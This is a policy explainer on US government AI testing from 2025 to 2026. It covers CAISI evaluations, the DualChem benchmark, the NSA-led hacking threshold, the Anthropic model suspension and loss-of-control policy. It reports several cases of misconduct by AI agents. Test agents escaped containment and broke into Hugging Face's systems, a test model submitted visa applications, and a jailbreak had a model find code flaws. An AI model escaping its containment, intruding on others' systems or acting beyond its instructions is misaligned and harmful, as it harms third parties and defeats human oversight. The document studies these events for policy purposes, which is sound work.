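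The centre also measured one kind of bias, which was political. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. None of the headline findings was about whether any model treated groups of people unfairly.

Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The test results support a narrower claim, that these three models were less secure than the American ones tested. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it seemed more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaking than other Chinese open-weight models. Some findings also go out of date quickly. In September 2025 a comparable American model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best model, but by May 2026 DeepSeek was usually cheaper.

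In 2026 the centre and its British counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. In 41 of the tasks, the model had to exploit flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs a website's code. The goal was to make V8 run any code the attacker chose, which is often how a break-in starts. Kimi K3 never succeeded, while the best comparison models succeeded in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

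The testers had switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models, so they compared the models' raw ability rather than what a member of the public could get from each one. The difference is small for Kimi K3. The Chinese model was weaker at hacking than the American ones but complied more readily, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that it helped with exploits and offensive operations without any pushback.

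All of these evaluations assess Chinese models, using American models for comparison. The AI Action Plan had called for the centre to publish such evaluations. But the models in its tables that are best at hacking are American, and the centre has told the public much less about them.

### DualChem

In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had built with the centre. The two had signed a research agreement in February 2025, before the first renaming, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts selected the benchmark's 600 questions, which cover subjects such as designing and making molecules, and reviewers with doctorates checked them.

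Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse. The DualChem questions are ambiguous because someone who asks how to synthesise a protein may want to make something useful or something dangerous, and the process can be the same. Scale also kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train models to pass.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. On average they answered roughly 50 percent of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 percent correctly. The same chemistry knowledge can help a student or a poisoner, so a high score is a sign of both usefulness and risk.

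More worryingly, models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

DualChem doesn't show how much a model would help a beginner make a chemical weapon. Researchers could measure that by giving two groups of beginners the same task, letting only one group use the model, and comparing the results. The reported figures also come from Scale itself, which sells testing. But the benchmark closely fits the centre's 2025 mandate, because chemical weapons are one of the three examples Lutnick gave.

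### Ten million dollars and no permanent director

The centre has about $10 million a year for this work. That is roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. This would put the British budget at about $80 million, although most of the leading AI companies are American.

It has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher took over and lost the job within days. The fullest account is *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times carried in June. It reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign, and that some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also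 been acting director since then.

Meanwhile, the centre was losing its public role. In May, White House officials had it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June, after Trump signed the order that created the "covered frontier model" category, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. The centre kept testing models, but outsiders could no longer learn from its results or check them.

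Some officials were angry with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A national security memorandum published the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out the centre. The National Security Agency now handles classified testing. OpenAI took the centre's side and asked the government to give the centre more money and responsibilities. The company may well have preferred civilian testers it knew to security officials who might delay a release.

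The halt was not complete, because the joint results with Britain on Kimi K3 came out after the June instruction. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* dates the model's release to 16 July. Even so, Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports, according to the Associated Press.

### Reporting to the White House

More recently, the administration asked the centre's officials to also report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press learned this from two former government officials who declined to be named, so few details are known.

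Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. The centre's results may influence decisions about hacking and bioweapons, and Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, and that this overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

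Others see an opportunity in moving the unit closer to the president, which could bring it attention and perhaps money. With a tiny budget and no permanent director, it has little influence inside a standards agency.

The critics have more evidence so far. The White House had already removed a director and stopped most of the centre's publications, and nobody has reported a larger budget. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing if the centre does not publish its reports. The centre was never fully independent, since it has always answered to the commerce secretary, and in 2025 Lutnick turned its results into a slogan.

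The centre would face another difficulty even if the White House left it alone. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have been promoting outside firms that vet their companies' safety practices, and Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role that leaves for government testing. One answer is that government testing could be more independent, because a company can limit what an evaluator it hires sees or end the arrangement. But the centre's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements, so companies could limit or end that too.

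## Weapons and hacking risks in the hands of the security agencies

The centre at NIST always shared the testing of dangerous models with other agencies. In 2024 officials divided the work on misuse by type of weapon and gave much of the classified work to agencies that already dealt with those weapons. They assigned nuclear risks to the Department of Energy and hacking to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum that had set out this division and ordered a new test that measures only hacking ability.

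### The Homeland Security report on AI and weapons

In his 2023 executive order, President Biden asked the Department of Homeland Security to assess how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office issued the report on 29 April 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The department did not publish it until late June, apparently after suggestions from presidential advisers, as reported in FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*.

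The main warning was that wide access to AI may give malicious people an "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks" (Bloomberg Government, *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team*, 2024). Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told GZERO Media that AI would lower barriers to entry for everyone, "including malign actors". She also wanted to protect AI's benefits for chemistry and biology, where the same tools can speed up the search for medicines.

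An attacker needs laboratory access as well as knowledge, and Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) notes that getting it was still a hurdle. The Department of Homeland Security worried that cloud labs, which run experiments for remote customers, could remove that hurdle. Someone might then have weapon components made without anyone at the lab realising what they were for.

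Some of the weaknesses had little to do with AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats*, the department was also concerned about gaps in American rules on biological and chemical security, and in their enforcement. The department found that AI developers already evaluated and red-teamed their own models, but in different ways, which makes it hard to compare companies' reassurances.

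### A different tester for each weapon

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on 24 October 2024. It named the agencies that would test models and gave them deadlines, which the table converts into dates.

| Danger | Agency | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Develop fast classified tests of how far a model could speed up attacks | 21 February 2025 |
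| Nuclear and radiological | Energy, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration | Develop classified and unclassified tests | 21 February 2025 |
| | | Complete first evaluations of a frontier model | 22 April 2025 |
| Chemical and biological | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI together | Write a roadmap for future classified tests | 22 May 2025 |
| | Energy | Start a pilot project able to run such tests | 21 July 2025 |
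| Several, including hacking, chemical and biological weapons | AISI | Test at least two frontier models before release, if companies cooperate | 22 April 2025 |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for a classified test. A tester can't judge whether a model's account of a bomb is correct without knowing the right answer, much of which is secret under American law. The Energy Department employs people who are allowed to know it. The department had to report within 30 days of receiving a model at the right level of classification, and to test the model both as the developer supplied it and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that might make it more dangerous. It also had to tell the president every year whether the results called for corrective action.

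Arrangements for chemistry and biology were much less advanced. No single agency was in charge, and the first product was only a roadmap for tests. One reason may have been the risk that someone would mistake the evaluations for weapons development, which the memorandum required the roadmap to guard against. A team that checks whether a model can make a virus more dangerous may end up with a recipe for doing so, and a foreign government that found out might not believe the work was a safety test. This problem is more awkward for biology than for nuclear evaluations, because the United States openly has nuclear weapons but has renounced biological ones.

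AISI, as the NIST centre was first called, did the general unclassified testing and was the main point of contact for developers. Other agencies had to send it their own test results within 30 days. Its tests also had to cover whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the building of other models that could do so. No security agency received a classified assignment on that subject.

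In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to bring the testers together. The institute chaired it, and its members came from agencies including the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were supposed to develop tests and run red-teaming exercises together, so that experts in pathogens and experts in language models would work on the same evaluations.

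Every deadline in the table fell after Biden left office. Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day but left the memorandum in force for more than 16 months, so the agencies still had their instructions. Because much of the work was classified, outsiders can't tell how much of it the agencies completed.

### A secret threshold for hacking

Hacking became a more pressing concern than the other dangers in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Mythos, only to selected partners, who could then strengthen their defences before anyone else had it. In May, Trump nearly issued an executive order that would have given the government 90 days to review such models, but he withdrew it over concerns that the delay would help China. The final version kept most of the draft's structure but cut the review to 30 days. This account comes from Ferren and Nguyen's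 *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

Trump signed that version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the process.

1. The Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how high a model must score to count as dangerous.
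2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is building reaches the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. A model that reaches the threshold is a covered frontier model.
4. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
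5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which comes before any public release. If a developer planned to give a covered model to a group of banks and hospitals on 1 November, the government could have it from 2 October. The developer would choose a later date to release it to the public.

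The order does not say what happens if the testers are alarmed, and the developer has no duty to fix or delay the model. The government gains time, because it can use the model to look for flaws in important software before attackers have anything as good. Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to confirm such flaws and coordinate the patches. Ferren thinks this will be hard, because finding flaws is often the easy part. Many water plants and school districts don't install the patches they already have, and the federal government has cut its cybersecurity workforce substantially.

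Unlike the compute thresholds of 2023, the new test measures a dangerous ability directly. But its threshold is secret, and a company can't know whether a model will reach it until it has built the model.

Trump also wrote that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The limit applies only to that section and leaves unchanged any power officials have under other laws, including any power to block a release. The Commerce Department used one of those laws ten days later.

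### The companion memorandum

On 5 June Trump signed a second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on the government's own use of AI for defence and intelligence. In it he complained that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with bureaucracy, and told agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a change from putting caution first to putting speed first.

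NSPM-11 also rescinded the 2024 memorandum, which had publicly assigned agencies to nuclear, chemical and biological testing. The new text does not replace those assignments. It mentions joint red-team exercises with companies and includes a request for standard testing methods from the NSA and others, but these are for systems that the national security agencies use. Trump called for a classified annex within 90 days, which may contain more. The Energy Department can keep testing models under its general powers. But no published directive of this kind now makes an agency responsible for checking whether a commercial model can help make a pathogen.

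The memorandum also limits companies' control over the government's AI. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. With some exceptions, they must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted in ways that conflict with the policy. The background to these rules is probably a dispute with Anthropic. Ferren recounts that the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk" in February after it refused to waive its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then kept using the company's model, Claude, while looking for a replacement.

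The two memoranda also treated bias differently. In 2024 Biden told the defence and intelligence agencies to take account of algorithmic bias when they revised their policies on using AI. Trump instead barred them from developing or using AI to "embed ideological bias", using "bias" in the same sense as he had for chatbots. He also said their use of AI must respect civil liberties and privacy law. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, dismisses this requirement as lip service.

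Trump ordered a policy on AI in national security systems, due in early September, that should match OMB's rules for civilian agencies as far as is appropriate. OMB had exempted the intelligence agencies from those safeguards, so the new policy might help people affected by these systems, depending on what officials consider appropriate.

### Finished but not published

The framework for covered frontier models was due on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final and that companies would come in the next day to discuss it, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), and it did not publish the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes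 voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

Semafor's *View*, a column by the journalist Reed Albergotti, reports that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish it. The column also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top models, not cheaper AI software.

The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and there is no sign that it has done so since. Mingyan Liu's critique of the process in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published on 9 October, objects that there is still no public definition of a covered frontier model.

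### What a hacking test misses

A model trained on the genomes of viruses could be good at proposing changes that help a virus spread, yet unable to write code. It would score zero on a hacking benchmark, so the NSA's director would have no reason to designate it. The 2023 order had a separate, much lower compute threshold for this kind of model.

The gap is smaller for general-purpose models. A model that is excellent at finding software flaws is probably also very good at chemistry and biology, so a hacking test will often incidentally identify models with those skills. Once the government has access to a model, nothing in the order stops it from asking about pathogens, but nothing requires it to ask either. The agencies in charge are a finance ministry, a signals intelligence agency and a cybersecurity agency.

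Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, mostly welcomed the order on the day of its release but wanted a broader test. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), their colleague Theo Bearman argues that the designation should also depend on a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) abilities and on how well it can speed up AI research by itself. Otherwise, the government may not see those dangers until they have arrived.

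O'Brien adds that the review period in the order counts back from a planned release, so it would never begin for a model that stays inside the company. Companies use their best models internally first, often long before the public sees them, and may never release some of them. A company could be using such a model to build the next one, which is one of the loss-of-control situations that worry people most.

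A hacking test also measures ability, whereas loss of control is partly about what a system does without being asked. Two models that break into the same number of practice networks on request would get the same score, even if only one of them would ever attack a real network on its own initiative. This difference was no longer hypothetical when officials finished the framework. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that rogue agents had broken into real companies a few weeks earlier.

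Starting with hacking still makes some sense, because it is the danger testers can measure most easily. An attack on a practice system either works or fails, and the test doesn't require handling a pathogen. Vinh Nguyen, Ferren's co-author, thinks the definition should extend to autonomous operations and scientific reasoning, but he also warns that too broad a definition would exhaust the few people able to do this work. That is a good reason for a government to begin narrowly, but a weak one for rescinding the assignments of other agencies that had already begun work on the other dangers.

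### The argument over secrecy and consent

Liu mainly objects that the NSA's director takes a leading part in setting the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has both the access and the expertise to catch mistakes. She also objects that the government has published no criteria for trusted partners. The lack of criteria matters commercially as well as for security, because a trusted partner can use the best available model weeks before its competitors.

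She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. But they do depend on the government, and several work for the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of AI companies than of the agency whose standards they were checking. Liu proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

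AI safety advocates object more broadly to the secrecy. Albergotti explains their objection by analogy, saying that nobody approves medicines by a secret method or hides car safety tests from the public, because people would not trust the results. He then partly defends the White House. He thinks there is not much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start. If the NSA learns that a model can break into a certain kind of system, publishing that would help attackers and might deprive the agency of a method it wants to use itself.

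An agency that defends networks and also breaks into foreign ones has a reason to leave some flaws unpatched, and the public can't see how it weighs this against the need to fix them.

Secrecy makes the most sense for the test questions and the exact threshold, because foreign governments could learn from them what the NSA considers difficult. There is much less reason to hide whether a designation exists, how long a review lasts, or the rules for choosing partners. This information would not help a hacker, and Congress can hardly judge the scheme without it.

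Analysts at the Congressional Research Service list three ways a voluntary scheme could fail: major developers might refuse to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short. Bearman says outside evaluators have already struggled to reach conclusions in the time companies gave them. The analysts also mention a risk of taking part, since the government would be collecting sensitive details of the most capable models in its own systems, where spies would look for them.

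Nguyen defends the voluntary review. He argues that the government needs the laboratories' help because only they can see what their models do, and that a company that cooperates willingly will explain far more than one that merely obeys. Ferren expects American developers to join, if only to avoid stricter rules later, but he has doubts about everyone else. Researchers have already used open-weight models to reproduce some of Mythos's approach to finding flaws, and a voluntary review in Washington does nothing to delay those models.

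The early evidence favours Ferren on participation. On 26 June another developer said that it had shown the government its new models and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. This was almost exactly the process the order had set out, and it came five weeks before the framework was ready. But the announcement also came two weeks after the government had in effect taken a competitor's best models off the market.

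### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5, which was on general release, or Mythos 5, a related model. The requirement also applied inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't separate Americans from foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

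The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed the cause was a jailbreak of Fable that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, it would stop nearly all new releases.

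Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, and the government published no evidence that it was larger. Another American company had raised the alarm, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, had spoken to the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, would neither confirm nor deny this when members of Congress asked him in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said in testimony reported by S&P Global (2026), adding that it was based on an evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the centre at NIST, which by then had instructions to stop publishing its assessments.

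The bureau used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has often sent these letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment to restrict sales to specific Chinese customers. This letter was the first used to cut off all foreigners.

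According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the letter relied on two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the bureau to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

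Neither provision easily supports what Lutnick did. The second concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Chinese spy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick never explained which military intelligence uses he meant.

The more basic question is whether anyone had exported anything. Fable's users send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back, but they never receive the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has been considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

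Commerce could reply that access might amount to handing over the technology slowly, because a rival laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review is unpersuaded. With enough effort, an engineer can also work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations say that giving a foreigner in the United States the running version is not an export. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make that an export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

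The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a better theory, that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it helps someone build a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such items. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government's legal position looks weak, but the worry behind it was better founded. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some basis for fearing how foreign intelligence services might use them.

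Lutnick then lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June he let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. The suspension had lasted 18 days. By then Anthropic had added safeguards against the jailbreak. It had also agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to a letter from Lutnick that Reuters saw and DW described.

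Members of Congress from both parties disliked the method. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy in private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should review the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

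Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. Companies that hear this will not regard the review as entirely voluntary. Trump's order rules out reading section 3 as a licensing requirement, but for 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to let a foreigner use its best models, and the official responsible has said he could do something similar again.

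### From safety to security

In July the Congressional Research Service described "an apparent shift in focus" from AI safety to AI security. Its analysts gave building human values into AI as an example of safety, which they associated with Biden's 2023 order. Their example of security was protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks.

There is good evidence that the vocabulary changed. Trump's officials took "safety" out of the name of the testing centre, and NSPM-11 defines "AI security" as keeping AI systems confidential, intact and available. A network engineer would define the security of an email server the same way. An AI system could fully meet this definition and still give useful advice to a terrorist.

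The two orders differ less than this contrast suggests, and officials in both administrations feared what a hacker could do with a capable model. The most detailed parts of Biden's order on dangerous models covered weapons, hacking and the theft of model weights, and hardly any of the order was about encoding human values. Trump's order aims to protect American AI from thieves, but its section on frontier models deals with how people could use such a model to attack other people's computers.

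The range of dangers covered has narrowed more than their nature has changed. A 2023 order publicly listed hacking alongside biological weapons and deception, and also had sections on civil rights and workers. The only danger Executive Order 14409 covers is hacking. It does not mention discrimination, and its only provision on jobs is about recruiting cybersecurity specialists.

NSPM-11 retains some of what people used to call safety, under other names. Agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is "controllable", which the memorandum defines as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and they must prioritize research on controllability. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by keeping AI under human control. But the requirement covers only systems the national security agencies use themselves, so it would not apply to a model that a company was running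 in its own laboratory and could no longer correct.

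## How loss of control entered federal policy

Security agencies mostly deal with enemies, so loss of control doesn't fit their work well. An AI system that acts against its operator's wishes has no foreign sponsor and may not involve a weapon. President Biden's 2023 executive order listed evasion of human control as a danger but assigned no security agency to deal with it. Yet the State Department had paid for a long report on the subject, which came out in 2024.

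### The Gladstone report

In late 2022 the State Department's nonproliferation bureau, which tries to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, hired a small company called Gladstone AI to assess the dangers of advanced AI and propose a response. Gladstone interviewed officials, outside experts and employees of the leading AI companies, and published its report, *Defense in Depth*, in March 2024.

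They divided the danger into weaponisation, the worst form of misuse, and loss of control, and warned that advanced AI could in the worst case threaten human survival. They proposed going much further than the 2023 executive order, with a new federal agency, a limit on the computing power developers could use without permission, and restrictions on publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with criminal penalties.

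Regulating training makes more sense for loss of control than for most kinds of misuse. A criminal usually has to steal a model or wait for a company to release it, but a model that evades its operators could do harm while the company is still testing it.

The report carried a disclaimer that it did not reflect the views of the State Department or the government, and an official repeated this to journalists. Such disclaimers are routine for contracted research, and RAND's assessment for Homeland Security had one too. But the State Department never adopted the plan, and no agency set up the licensing system.

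The evidence was also thin. Interviews can show that people inside AI companies are worried, but not how likely the feared events are, and worried people may be more willing to talk. Gladstone also briefed officials on AI, so it had some interest in getting them to take the subject seriously. Later that year, the RAND team dismissed scenarios in which AI takes control from humanity as thought exercises. The government had paid for two reports that nearly contradicted each other, and neither team had much data.

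### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee is to study AI more advanced than the systems now in use, including artificial general intelligence, and work out how the armed forces should adopt and govern it. This was a change from 2016, when White House advisers argued that concerns about general AI should have little effect on policy.

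The committee could address loss of control, but mainly in systems that the armed forces might use. Its remit would not clearly cover a company whose model escaped during a test.

The committee also works in a department that had already decided to move quickly on AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes the committee as part of the administration's effort to speed up adoption. It quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intended, so imperfect alignment is one of the main causes of loss of control. Pentagon officials had recognized this danger and decided that moving slowly was worse, which makes it harder for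 a committee under them to recommend a delay.

### The breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to contain them and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Several similar incidents came to light within weeks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite three that Anthropic disclosed from its own tests, and a Wired article about Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had also got out.

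Politicians reacted quickly. Two members of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Advocacy groups asked for a federal investigation. More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

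How alarming the summer's incidents were depends partly on what the testers had told the agents to do. Suppose a tester asks an agent to obtain a file but forgets to rule out other people's computers, and the agent breaks into a stranger's server. It is behaving like the cleaning robot in the 2016 report that switches off its own vision to avoid seeing any mess. Better instructions might have prevented this. It would be more alarming if the tester had told the agent to stay inside the test environment and it had left anyway, because then better instructions would not be enough. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list what the agents were told among the questions the incidents left open, and note that the companies' reports varied in detail and rigour.

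Both cases count as loss of control, though on a small scale. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity as a whole to lose control. To do that, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The incidents are weak evidence about extinction, but they show that AI agents can cause real harm that nobody asked for, a possibility that officials could previously treat as speculation.

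### An accord and a new name for AI

On 29 September, Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies and announced that they had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The Associated Press article *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says the industry would in effect police itself. Trump has called it "morally binding".

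The accord concerns how companies run themselves, so it could help with both misuse and loss of control. An external auditor might be especially useful for loss of control, because it could examine models that a company uses only internally, which the review in Trump's June order does not cover. But the auditor's usefulness depends on what the company lets it see, and a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty under the accord.

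On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" on their websites and in reports, letters and policy documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that agencies don't have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants. Trump's reason for the change was that the technology is powerful and "artificial" makes it sound fake.

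The order changes nothing about misuse or loss of control, but it makes loss of control harder to discuss. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for machines that surpass people in every field, which are the machines they most fear losing control of. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, Trump defined the new term, "super intelligence", as covering everything that already counts as AI under federal law. This includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, such as a spam filter. Officials who want to warn about machines far more capable than people will therefore need another term.

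Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and recommend whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, the term "AI" could become useful again, but a careless change could cause problems in every statute that relies on the current definition.

### The Super Intelligence Force

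On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and there are three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
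- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce

The White House has released few details about the task force, but the Hindustan Times summarises what others have reported of its charter. The members include Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government. The task force will look at biosecurity and at risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply.

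*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force formally adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It then had 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play. Its report to Trump will reportedly cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The list omits jobs and discrimination, although two of the vice chairs run agencies that deal with workers and consumers.

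Much of the task force's early work is about getting companies to report incidents. Michael will build a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, and the task force's charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require companies to report them. The three named categories suit misuse better than loss of control, because they are usually things that people do. A model that deceived its testers would fit none of them, so whether a company had to report it might depend on how officials interpreted "other" problems.

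In practice, the task force has already dealt with an AI system's own behaviour. Stan reports that its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week the task force's leaders issued a warning to AI companies, saying they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action.

Few laws back up this warning. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting, and Eastern Eye notes that the administration is not presenting the task force as a conventional regulator. No agency has clear legal power to order a company to shut down a system that has escaped the company's control, though a bill in Congress would create that power. The government can still pressure companies, as it did in June when the Commerce Department suspended two of Anthropic's models.

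Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, expects AI rules to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. That comparison overstates the task force's power. The Federal Reserve can send examiners into a bank and order it to change its practices, while the task force mostly has to persuade companies.

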